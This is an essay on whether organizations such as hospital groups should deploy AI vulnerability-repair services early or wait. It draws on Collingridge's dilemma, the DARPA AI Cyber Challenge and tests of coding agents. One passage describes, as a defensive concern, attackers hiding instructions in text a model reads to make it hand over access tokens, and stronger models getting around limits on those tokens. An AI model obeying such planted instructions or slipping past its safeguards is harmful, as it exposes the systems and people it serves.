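# Early AI Defenses: What Deployment Teaches and How Early Designs Become Locked In

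## The case for deploying early and the case against

Early AI defenses are protective systems that organizations build with current AI models and use against present threats. Some find and repair software flaws, while others screen orders for synthetic DNA or watch for signs of a new pathogen. Because AI models improve quickly, a better system will probably become possible soon after one is installed. Installing early provides protection and experience, but it can also lock in standards, suppliers and software designs, which can delay or prevent the adoption of a better system.

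In one example, a vendor offers a hospital group an AI service that searches the software on the group's servers and medical devices for flaws, then writes, tests and installs a repair for each one. The service works fairly well, but the group's managers have good reason to think that a much better one, built on stronger models, may exist in a year.

The service on offer is an *early system*, a defensive AI system that people build and use with the models they have. Its *successor* is the better system that stronger AI makes possible later. If the managers sign, their staff will learn things that no vendor's demonstration could have shown them, such as which machines nobody can restart while a patient depends on them. A *field lesson* is knowledge of this kind, gained by running a system under real conditions. The staff will also connect the service to the device inventory, write procedures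 around it and train colleagues to use it. Moving to the successor would mean redoing much of that work, with some risk that a device fails during the change. The *switching cost* is everything the group must spend or risk in the move. *Lock-in* occurs when that cost is so high that the group keeps the early system although a better one exists.

The example is invented, but the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal research funder, is trying to develop this kind of service. According to *UPGRADE*, ARPA-H's description of its autonomous hospital defense program, attentive vendors patch consumer products in days or weeks, while health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. Hospitals have many connected devices but few IT staff, and they can seldom spare a device for testing. *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* names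 ten teams that will share an initial commitment of up to $43 million. The agency's goal, not yet achieved, is for hospitals to secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months.

### Why a short-lived system can still pay

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, sets out the main argument for acting early. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how society might handle rapid AI progress, and concerns existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want AI tools sooner in several fields, including information security. They concede that markets will supply most valuable applications soon after models become good enough, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But when models improve quickly, their capabilities can change greatly in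 a few months, and a defensive tool that arrives before the matching attack tool may do far more good than the same tool arriving later.

The obvious worry about deploying early is that the work will not last. Much of what a builder adds to a present-day model is a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and divides its work, and the next model may not need it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this, but argue that a scaffold can still be worth building if the extra performance comes during a critical period, or if it produces something that compounds, such as good data on the task. Discussing the paper on a podcast, Vaintrob gave the example of a boost that lasts only until the next GPT model wipes it out completely, which could still have been very valuable if serious trouble came before then.

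Some evidence suggests that software security has entered such a period. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026. That is more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, by the company's account, can discover such flaws on its own. The count covers only flaws that were found and reported, so it reflects defenders' work and doesn't directly measure attacks. Still, attackers can use a published flaw to target any machine that hasn't been patched, and they have plenty of time to do so if a hospital needs a year to install the patch.

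Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that such organizations can no longer leave their defenses as they are. Their "trailing-edge organizations" rely on old software, have small security teams and patch slowly. Many firms fit this description. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They say such firms have mostly got by because attacks took skilled human labor and there were far more vulnerable targets than skilled attackers. AI makes each attack cheaper and lets attackers exploit a flaw sooner, so a firm that catches up with today's best defenders would still be too slow. This argument rests on economic reasoning about what attackers will do rather than measurements of what they have done, but it does mean that the hospital group cannot assume its past luck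 will continue.

Early use also teaches people how to automate, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest using AI applications somewhat before they seem immediately useful. They advise organizations to identify self-contained tasks with clear inputs and outputs, standardize their procedures, and keep examples of good work for training later systems. The hospital group, for example, might keep an accurate inventory of devices and a record of which repairs broke which machines. Both would still be useful when the successor system arrived.

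Vaintrob's interviewer raised the opposing view that AI advances mainly through general models trained with ever more computing power, and that these tend to replace specialized tools within a couple of years. She agreed that this was a reason for some skepticism. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes a similar concession, citing machine translation, where deep learning made earlier tools obsolete. It proposes aiming for near-term gains and favoring work that stays useful when methods change, such as collecting high-quality datasets, over scaffolding for one particular model. The main paper adds that some work can wait, since people can spend their effort elsewhere if a later model will do the job cheaply and little depends on having it done now.

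So the Forethought case is narrower than a general call to build now. It is also addressed to people who build and fund tools, whereas the hospital group buys them, which changes who benefits. The hospitals and their patients get protection during a dangerous year, but the hospitals also bear the switching cost. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the vendor gets most of the data and the skill in building such systems, and its later customers benefit from both.

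### Collingridge's dilemma

The classic argument on the other side comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know what those effects are or will be and can change the technology. The two conditions rarely hold together, because early on people can change the technology easily but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so, and by the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow".

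Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates this as a formal dilemma. People either try to control a technology by predicting its consequences and fail because the predictions are unreliable, or react to the consequences as they unfold and fail because the technology has become rigid. Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. By the time these effects were clear, the car was hard to change. A mature technology is rigid because changing it means changing many others that have grown up around it. Collingridge called this rigidity entrenchment, and Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), relate it to the idea of lock-in that the economist Brian Arthur set out in 1989.

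The hospital group would face the dilemma on a small scale. When it signs, it can choose almost any supplier, data format or division of work between the service and its own staff, but it has little idea which choice it will regret. Some years later it will know, but by then its maintenance contracts and everyday routines will be built around the early system. Collingridge was writing about harmful social effects, whereas the group's regret may be milder, because an early defense might do no harm and still keep out a better one.

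He responded to the dilemma by giving up on prediction and favoring decisions that are easy to correct. He defined these as decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can undo it fast. He called the cost of applying the remedy the *control cost*. Genus and Stirling explain that when nobody can tell that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since the buyer loses less if the choice proves wrong. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure. By these tests, a short subscription at one hospital looks better than a long contract across the whole group with custom network equipment.

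Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for. The answer depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy adds that when a problem is pressing, a less flexible approach can be equally or more reasonable. He concludes, more modestly than Collingridge, that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct. That rule seems more usable for a hospital, which may urgently need protection and have at least a rough idea of what could go wrong.

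Experience since 1980 also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but often manageable. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, and worse when the risk depended heavily on how people and institutions responded to it. An automated patching service carries both kinds of risk. Hospitals already understand that a bad repair could stop a ventilator, and they can test for that beforehand. Growing dependence on one supplier results from the buyers' own behavior, and they may not notice it until they try to leave.

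### Fast models and slow institutions

In Collingridge's account, a technology's faults become clear over time, but AI models are also replaced over time. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it measured how long each leading model had held the top score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

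These figures need careful reading because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October 2025 by scoring 150.48 to GPT-5's 150.00, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. But small increases add up. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 161.29, and its whole confidence interval lies above that of GPT-5, which was then less than nine months old. A buyer can therefore safely ignore most single changes of leader, but not the combined improvement over a year.

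Health care technology, by contrast, can take a year or more to patch at scale. At the recent rate, the lead would change about seven times before one round of repairs reached every device. Patching is routine work. New purchases and new standards are unlikely to go faster, because a purchase also requires bids, legal review and training, and a standard requires agreement among many organizations.

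ARPA-H's own program shows how AI models can advance while a defense is still being planned. *Module Announcement; Universal PatchinG and Remediation for Autonomous DEfense (UPGRADE)* (2024) invited proposals on July 2, 2024, with a deadline of September 18. On September 12, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it took the lead on Epoch AI's index. A bidder who had drafted a plan around the best model available in July had six days to revise it. By Epoch AI's estimate, the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A research program can let its teams change models along the way, but a hospital that has bought and tested a finished product may have less freedom to do so.

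The pace of AI progress worsens Collingridge's dilemma because reasons to change a system appear sooner and more often, while contracts and testing take as long as before. It also undermines the simplest argument for waiting, which is that a much better service will be available soon. If that service is always about a year away, a group that waits now will have the same reason to wait next year and will never install anything. To justify a delay, managers need to identify a specific change they expect, such as a drop in a repair failure rate that is too high today but already falling.

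Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that early choices persist. In the appendices to their paper, they discuss *path dependence*, the way earlier choices shape which later ones are likely or easy to make. What people build depends on the foundations available, and one generation's application sometimes becomes the base for the next. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see this mostly as an opportunity, because whoever introduces a good design early can influence what follows. A poor design introduced early can have the same influence, so much of the disagreement is about whether builders know enough yet to tell good designs from poor ones.

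### Deploying widely, running a pilot, or waiting

Wide deployment would put the service in every hospital and connect it to the group's inventory and maintenance systems. This would give the most protection while the danger lasts, and it would provide more lessons from the field by exposing the service to the greatest variety of equipment. It would also make the service hardest to replace. The thin staffing that makes a trailing-edge organization vulnerable also leaves it few people to carry out a second migration when the successor arrives.

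A limited pilot might cover one hospital for a fixed term, with the existing patching process still running alongside. If the service works poorly, the group can remove it cheaply, which is the kind of reversibility Collingridge recommended. But the other hospitals stay unprotected, and a small trial may miss rare failures or those that occur only on equipment the chosen hospital does not own. A pilot without a firm end date can also become the group's standard system without anyone deciding that it should.

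A hospital group that waits keeps its present arrangements, which also come with suppliers and habits, as well as a year-long patching delay. It avoids committing to the early system but learns little about its own needs, so unless other hospitals publish what they find, it will choose the successor with incomplete information. It can still use the time to clean up its device inventory, which any later system will need.

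To compare the three options, the managers have to count, for each one over the same period, the damage from attacks before the successor arrives, the value of what the staff learn, and the cost of installing the successor. The choice between a pilot and wide deployment depends heavily on how much of that learning one hospital can provide and how much harm the others would suffer while they waited.

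## What an early deployment teaches

Studies of aircraft, telephone exchanges and factory machines suggest that engineers can predict only some of the ways a system might fail, so a pilot could teach the hospital group about others. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that ended in 2025, provides similar evidence about AI systems that repair software.

### Learning by using

A manufacturer's costs tend to fall as its workers gain practice, which economists call *learning by doing*. The economist Nathan Rosenberg described a related gain, *learning by using*, which comes to the people who operate a product. One of his examples in *Inside the Black Box* (1982) is the JT3D, a jet engine made by Pratt & Whitney. Maintenance costs rose during its first year in service because, unexpectedly, the engine ran too hot for its lubricants and parts wore out quickly. Costs then fell, typically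 to 30% of their initial level over a decade.

Some of these savings come from learning how little maintenance a machine needs. Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, explain that a manufacturer rightly has an untried aircraft serviced more often than it needs, because only long use shows which overhauls can safely wait. As an example of growing operating skill, they cite the cost of flying one seat for one mile on a Boeing 707, which fell from 1.56 cents in 1959 to 1.0 cent in 1964. They also warn that savings credited to learning can have other causes. A hospital's engineers might learn in a similar way if they approved every AI-written repair at first and gradually found out which ones they could let through without review.

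Software followed the same pattern long before today's AI. When Bell Laboratories introduced electronic telephone exchanges, its staff found it harder than expected to program the machines to respond correctly to everything callers might do. According to a history of the laboratories that Rosenberg quotes, they could remove the remaining faults only by putting the exchanges into service with real traffic.

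In each case a system fails under a condition that its designers did not foresee, and somebody notices. An engineer then finds the cause, and the designers change the system or its users change how they work. Developers go through a similar cycle before release. *The Problem-Solving Process* describes how they think of a solution, build a model of it and of the setting where people will use it, run the two together and study the errors. The weak point is the model of the setting, which includes only what the developers thought to put in, so a false assumption about the users' surroundings can go undetected in every test.

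### Surprises from two factory machines

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (1995) examines how such assumptions come to light. Eric von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied two machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other, a robot arm with a camera, placed components on the dots. Separate engineering groups had designed them, and the first of each type had been running for 18 months and two years. Through interviews, von Hippel and Tyre identified 27 problems that had appeared in the factories, were serious enough to repair and had a known cause. Users or developers had known about five of these before installation, but neither group had anticipated the other 22.

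In one case, the robot arm's camera worked well in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory because of the color of the boards. The factory had sent the designers green sample boards, but some production boards were light yellow, and the camera could not pick out the metal patterns against that background. Factory staff knew that the colors varied but didn't realize the designers would care, and the designers had not thought to ask.

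In another case, the designers knew the relevant fact but missed its importance. The factory put solder paste on each board before adding the components. In the laboratory, the designers used adhesive tape instead, because solder would have made them subject to costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the mounds of paste turned out to be firm enough to push components sideways.

In 15 of the 22 surprises, information that could have prevented the problem already existed during design. The designers had it in ten of those cases, and only the factory had it in the other five. Better preparation would still not easily replace field use, because the designers would have had to check a huge number of possible interactions, and check them again whenever the design changed. The circuit board's color, for example, mattered only because the designers had chosen a particular camera and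 lighting, and a board has a great many other properties. A failure in the factory shows at once which interaction matters. Von Hippel and Tyre call this process *interference finding*, and they saw it in all 22 cases.

The remaining seven problems arose only after installation, so even perfect preparation would have missed them. In five cases, people working with the machine decided they wanted something different from it. Operators of the robot arm, for example, had to correct component positions far more often than anyone had expected. They found that a command deep in a menu let them do this quickly, then asked for an easier way to reach the command. In the other two cases, engineers elsewhere in the process changed something. One group made the boards' plastic coating slightly thinner for reasons of its own, and the inspection machine's laser began to measure the metal underneath.

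The sample is small, comes from a single company, and leaves out problems whose cause nobody had found, which may have been the subtlest. Still, the proportions give the hospital group a rough idea of what to expect. Many early failures will involve facts that somebody at the hospital already knows, such as which monitors run old software versions. Others will appear later, as staff change how they use the service and suppliers change the devices around it.

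### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A *cyber reasoning system* is a program that finds, confirms and repairs software vulnerabilities without human help. From 2023 to 2025, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H to encourage teams to build them. Seven of the 42 entrants advanced from the semifinal in August 2024 to the final a year later.

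Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They examined all seven systems' code and the competition's records, and spoke with every finalist team. Several of the researchers had competed, some on the winning team, and others had worked for the organizers, so they had unusual access but were not independent.

In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and its system worked through 53 tasks drawn from real open-source projects. The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities in these projects. Most were new ones modeled on past flaws, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw and three to six for a repair. It could earn up to seven more for correctly linking its findings about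 the same flaw. Late or inaccurate submissions lost points.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43, or 68%. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. The counts combine the work of seven systems, so a buyer of any one of them would have had fewer flaws found and repaired. The table, based on data from Zhang and colleagues, shows how widely the teams differed.

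| Team | Final score | Spending on cloud and models | Repairs counted | Share of repairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 4 | 75.0% |
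| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 3 | 33.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability, meaning whether a system kept working. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but fell behind after the third and fourth of the seven phases, probably because of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Its 47 test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space when built, enough to crash a system that did not manage its disk carefully. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its repair points to a bug in its submission code. Even Team Atlanta's system failed without warning on every task from one Java project. Some of these explanations are informed guesses, because the teams chose which operating records to send to the organizers.

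Zhang and colleagues tried established techniques on each of the 63 planted flaws to find out how much the methods themselves had mattered. *Fuzzing*, which runs a program on a huge number of altered inputs to see which make it crash, found 34 flaws on its own. The researchers also gave two repair agents an input that triggered each flaw. MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system, correctly repaired 31 flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, repaired 33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying these techniques reliably would have placed in the top three.

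That conclusion is hypothetical because the figures combine three attempts per flaw under laboratory conditions, without the scheduling and disk problems that stopped real finalists. But the conclusion fits an older pattern. Rosenberg quotes the economist Burton Klein, who thought radar developers had probably spent more on reliability than on all other problems combined.

Some of the finalists' mistakes closely resemble the yellow circuit boards. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run. The organizers ran each test 100 times by default, but systems that ran a test only once discarded correct answers. Their builders had assumed that a real crash would happen on the first run, much as the camera's designers had assumed that all boards were green.

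The organizers also learned from running the competition. In the semifinal, a team's repair counted only if its own system had produced an input that triggered the flaw, which penalized systems good at repair but weak at discovery. The final tested each repair against triggering inputs from all the teams. The semifinal also required a lot of engineering to prepare each software project, so the organizers switched to OSS-Fuzz, an existing setup for testing open-source software. These changes make progress between the two rounds harder to measure. DARPA reports that the repair rate rose from 25% to 68%, but some of that increase may have come from the fairer rule.

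Before the scored final, the teams also had three practice rounds that mirrored it but used different tasks. Several systems still failed in the final, which suggests that even a realistic rehearsal can leave out a project that would make a system fail.

### Repairs that pass every test

A *semantically incorrect patch* is a repair that passes every automatic check but leaves the flaw in place or breaks something else. Zhang and colleagues had two experts check the reference agents' repairs by hand. The automatic checks had confirmed that the repaired program could still be built, that the input that triggered the flaw no longer did so, and that the project's own tests passed. Claude Code's repairs passed these checks for 53 flaws, but the experts rejected 20 of those repairs (38%). They rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

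Many of the rejected repairs treated the symptom and left the cause alone. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for instance, an agent might cap the number of repetitions. Others changed what the program did. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colors at their edges. If a repair to a patient monitor had a similar side effect, the hospital might not notice until a nurse questioned a reading.

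The more accurate finalists did better than the reference agents, with 16% to 21% of their repairs semantically incorrect. The comparison is rough because finalists could choose which repairs to submit. These finalists had tested each repair against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or asked a model to criticize the result. Shellphish, which fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes, had no wrong repairs among the 11 that counted. Theori and Fuzzing Brain had far more rejections, but these came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks, so their totals are a weaker measure of the general quality of their repairs.

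These rates are for 2025 models, and Zhang and colleagues note that coding agents performed strikingly well in a 2026 evaluation. Even with a lower error rate, a hospital would still need a way to detect the wrong repairs. Checking also takes a lot of expert time, about a person-week to review each reference agent's work.

### The people who receive the reports

Open-source projects depend on maintainers, the developers who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. The competition's organizers gave more points for work that would save maintainers time and deducted points for work that would waste it. But the penalty for guessing was fairly small. A system that was wrong half the time on a task lost only 6% of its score for that task, even though a maintainer has to spend time on every bad report. The penalty still mattered among the top teams, where it kept Theori out of second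 place.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, because they were overwhelmed by AI-written reports. The developers of FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, objected to receiving reports of flaws without repairs. These two complaints need different remedies. More accurate models would reduce the number of false reports that a project like curl has to check. But they could make things worse for FFmpeg, because they would find more real flaws, and true reports also create work. FFmpeg's developers need somebody to write and test the repairs.

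The competition's final also included curl, with five tasks and six planted flaws. The code made the technical problem realistic, but the contest had no way for curl's maintainers to stop accepting reports.

Weeding out false reports automatically is also difficult. The organizers sent the finalists 13 reports from conventional code-checking tools, five of them false. Three teams mainly judged a report by whether their system had triggered the flaw, so they could confirm true reports but had no way to dismiss false ones. Among the teams that used a model to decide, 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 of the 13 correctly and Shellphish nine.

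Reports of flaws are much easier to count than completed repairs. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws disclosed in June 2026, for example, does not show how many have been fixed. The competition provides a little more detail, because its systems found real flaws as well as planted ones. DARPA counted 18 real flaws and 11 repairs shortly after the final, while the later study by Zhang and colleagues counts 25 and 12. On either count, many real flaws reached maintainers without a repair. Even when a system wrote one, maintainers had to decide whether to accept it, and users then had to install the new version.

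### Which lessons last

A lesson from deploying a defense is durable if it would still help someone choose or build the defense's successor, and perishable if it matters only because of a weakness in a particular model.

Knowledge of what users need usually lasts. Wireshark will still need a great deal of disk space when a stronger model analyzes it, and maintainers will still want a repair along with a report. Knowledge of how people work, such as who approves a change and when a device can go out of service, also tends to last. So do methods of checking results, since testing a repair against several triggering inputs makes sense whichever model wrote it. Airlines and engine makers carry knowledge forward in a similar way. According to Rosenberg, they plan for the maintenance of future engines during the design phase, preparing manuals, tools, spare parts and training.

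Much of what the finalists built around their models seems less likely to last. Trail of Bits broke each problem into small steps that mid-tier models could handle, and avoided the most capable reasoning models. The 42-b3yond-6ug team ran its repair agent with 16 combinations of settings and background information, hoping one would work. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler designs, but they think conventional tools such as fuzzers will remain useful alongside models, whose output is still sometimes fabricated or inconsistent.

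A single failure can teach both short-lived and lasting lessons. The 38% error rate describes one version of Claude Code and is already out of date, but the 20 wrong repairs behind it can serve as test cases for years because each one shows how a bad repair can get past automatic checks. A hospital that keeps its own examples could use them to test every successor a vendor offers.

A hospital's knowledge of its own needs will gradually go out of date as things change after installation. Such changes caused seven of the 22 surprises in von Hippel and Tyre's study. Lessons are also lost if nobody records them. The competition's organizers collected data mainly for monitoring and scoring, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues can only suggest why Trail of Bits and Theori faded. They recommend that future organizers record each system's intermediate results and decisions for later study. The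 hospital group could require the same records in its contract. Otherwise, the vendor may be the only one who learns why something failed.

### Whether a competition or a pilot is enough

If people learned all this from a six-day competition that endangered no one, managers might well ask why they should install an immature system across a whole hospital group.

A competition is better than a deployment for answering some questions. The organizers knew which flaws they had planted, so they could count the nine that every system missed, while a hospital can't count what its service has overlooked. Organizers can also compare several systems on the same tasks, and a failed repair harms nobody.

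There is also a good argument for keeping the first deployments few. Rosenberg quotes William Hughes, who studied new power station designs and thought an industry should build perhaps two to six pioneering units in the first two or three years. Hughes argued that some problems appear only after years of operation, and that building more units of a similar kind does not shorten the wait. The factory study also supports starting with a pilot, since von Hippel and Tyre found that within a month users spotted most of the mismatches already present at installation.

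But Hughes was writing about similar units, and hospitals differ. Tyre and von Hippel (1997) found in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* that different settings contain different clues about a problem and offer different resources for solving it. The green circuit boards show what can go wrong when designers rely on samples that lack the range found in real use. A single pilot hospital might be such a sample, and a longer pilot would not widen its range.

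A small pilot can also miss a rare failure. Suppose each repair independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a device restart unexpectedly. The probability that a pilot with 200 repairs would reveal the problem is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. With 3,000 repairs across the group, the probability rises to about 95%, but on average three devices would have restarted unexpectedly, possibly while patients depended on them.

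The De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, shows how much harm that can do. Rosenberg and colleagues describe its operation as very successful until metal fatigue destroyed two aircraft and airlines stopped flying it. It returned to service only shortly before the larger and faster Boeing 707 arrived, and it never recovered its place in the market, so its maker got little benefit from what the failures had taught. A hospital group that deploys widely would therefore want to introduce the service in stages and be able to stop repairs everywhere when one goes wrong.

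Some lessons require real users. A competition can measure whether a repair works, but it cannot show whether a nurse will postpone it, an engineer will start approving repairs without reading them, or maintainers will refuse the reports. A pilot can show some of this if the staff depend on the service for their daily work. If they treat it as a trial and double-check everything, the pilot will reveal little about how they would behave once they trusted the service. Budgets will also differ from those in a competition. Zhang and colleagues point out that the finalists could spend hundreds of dollars on each task, while individual developers and small teams need something cheap that runs on one machine.

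Real adversaries are even harder to replace. An attacker can study a widely used repair service, learn which flaws it tends to miss and concentrate on those, whereas the planted flaws did not change in response to the systems looking for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions could let systems attack one another's repairs. That would reproduce some of this adaptation, but rival teams would still have a fixed schedule and common rules. Criminals can wait, and they have little reason to work hard to defeat a service that protects only one hospital. A small pilot may therefore run for a long time without anyone learning how well the service withstands a determined attacker.

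## Which parts of an early system stronger models make obsolete

If the hospital group's vendor put a stronger model into its repair service, some of the software around the old model would become unnecessary, some might limit the new model, and the rest would be as useful as before. Whether a part stays useful depends mostly on why the developers added it.

### How a workaround outlives its purpose

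A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and a long task can fill it. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared this limit, a habit they called "context anxiety". They added resets to the scaffold, which cleared the window during the task. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show the habit in the same scaffold, so the resets had become "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

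Any workaround can become obsolete in the same way. Developers see a model fail, write software to get around the failure, and later switch to a model that doesn't fail that way. The workaround keeps running until somebody tests the system without it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that these leftovers can also limit the new model's performance. For example, a reset might throw away text that Opus 4.5 could have used.

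A part's gain, g(m), is the system's score on model m with the part minus its score without it. The part is aging if g(m) falls toward zero as the model gets stronger, and it does harm once g(m) is negative. Anthropic did not publish such scores for the resets, so its example shows that the original problem disappeared but not how much the leftover resets lowered the system's score.

For some parts, g(m) rises instead. *Compaction* lets a model summarize its earlier work and continue from the summary. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it, apparently because it could not choose what was worth remembering. With the same setup, the stronger Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 68% and 84%.

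Security restrictions can become obsolete in a more dangerous way, because a stronger model may be able to get around them. An attacker may hide instructions in text that a model reads to get it to hand over the access tokens it uses to log in to other systems. Developers can limit what each token permits, but Anthropic's engineers point out that this assumes there are things the model cannot do with a limited token. That assumption gets weaker as models improve, so they kept the tokens entirely out of the environment where model-written code runs. At every upgrade, the hospital group would need to recheck any safeguard that depends on the model being unable to get around it.

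Anthropic sells both the models and a hosted service for running them, so it has a commercial interest in telling customers to build less of their own scaffold. Results from outside tests are more mixed.

### Team Atlanta's test of general coding agents

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by members of Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, is the most relevant test for a repair service. They tried ten configurations of general coding agents on the 63 planted flaws from the competition's final. The configurations combined four frameworks, or ready-made scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot), with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all in their latest versions as of February 2026.

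Each agent received a project's code, an input that made the program crash and the log of the crash. The testers kept the default settings and added no prompts or tuning. After each attempt, they ran the same automatic checks as Zhang and colleagues. If a patch failed a check, the agent saw the error and could try again, up to three attempts in total. The testers then reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand. As a baseline, they used Zhang and colleagues' earlier result for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

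| Configuration | Flaws correctly repaired, out of 63 | Share correct among repairs that passed the automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 baseline | 33 (52%) | about 62% |
| Weakest in 2026 | about 36 (57%) | about 60% |
| Best in 2026 | about 45 (71%) | about 80% |

The model mattered more than the framework. Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 clearly improved the results, while changing the framework usually changed the result by only a few patches. Models also did not need their own vendor's framework. Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex did better than OpenAI's Codex CLI with the same model, and Copilot with Opus 4.6 did better than Claude Code.

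Even with the best configuration, about 20% of patches were semantically incorrect, close to the 16% to 21% that the more accurate finalists achieved in 2025 by adding their own checks. A stronger model with default settings thus seems to have made up for the lack of some of those checks. The comparison is loose because the finalists repaired a different selection of flaws and could withhold patches they doubted.

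Each configuration ran only once, because checking the patches took so much work, so differences of a few patches could be due to chance. The 2025 baseline had the advantage of combining three runs, so the true improvement may be larger than the table suggests. But Claude Code had also moved from version 1 to version 2, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone. The newer models might also have seen something about the flaws in training. Zhang and colleagues had guarded against this by picking a model whose training data ended in October 2024. Team Atlanta doesn't discuss the risk, although the organizers had not yet released all the challenge details.

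Most importantly, the 2026 test did not compare the agents with the full competition systems. The agents never had to find a flaw, produce an input that triggered it, divide disk space among dozens of tasks or decide which repairs to submit. Failures in the parts of the systems that handled these jobs decided much of the 2025 ranking, and the 2026 test does not show whether stronger models would prevent them.

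### When extra agents stop helping

Many scaffolds divide the work among several agents. For example, one might plan, others carry out parts of the plan, and another check the results. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues examined when this helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from three companies, for 260 configurations in all. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same.

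The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Above a certain level, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier and more detailed version, puts the level at about 45% accuracy. The figure comes from a regression in which the estimated effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

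where P is the accuracy of a single agent, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is about 0.17, or slightly above average, which corresponds to roughly 45% of tasks solved. For a more accurate agent, the regression predicts that helpers will lower the score.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to the effort that coordination takes. With a fixed budget, every message between agents uses up effort that could have gone into the task, and each agent sees only a summary of what the others know. In a planning game based on Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could see. The four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. But on financial analysis, where agents could study filings and news in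 parallel, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher. The benchmark closest to vulnerability repair is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems reported on GitHub. All four kinds of team scored 2% to 15% lower than the single agent on it.

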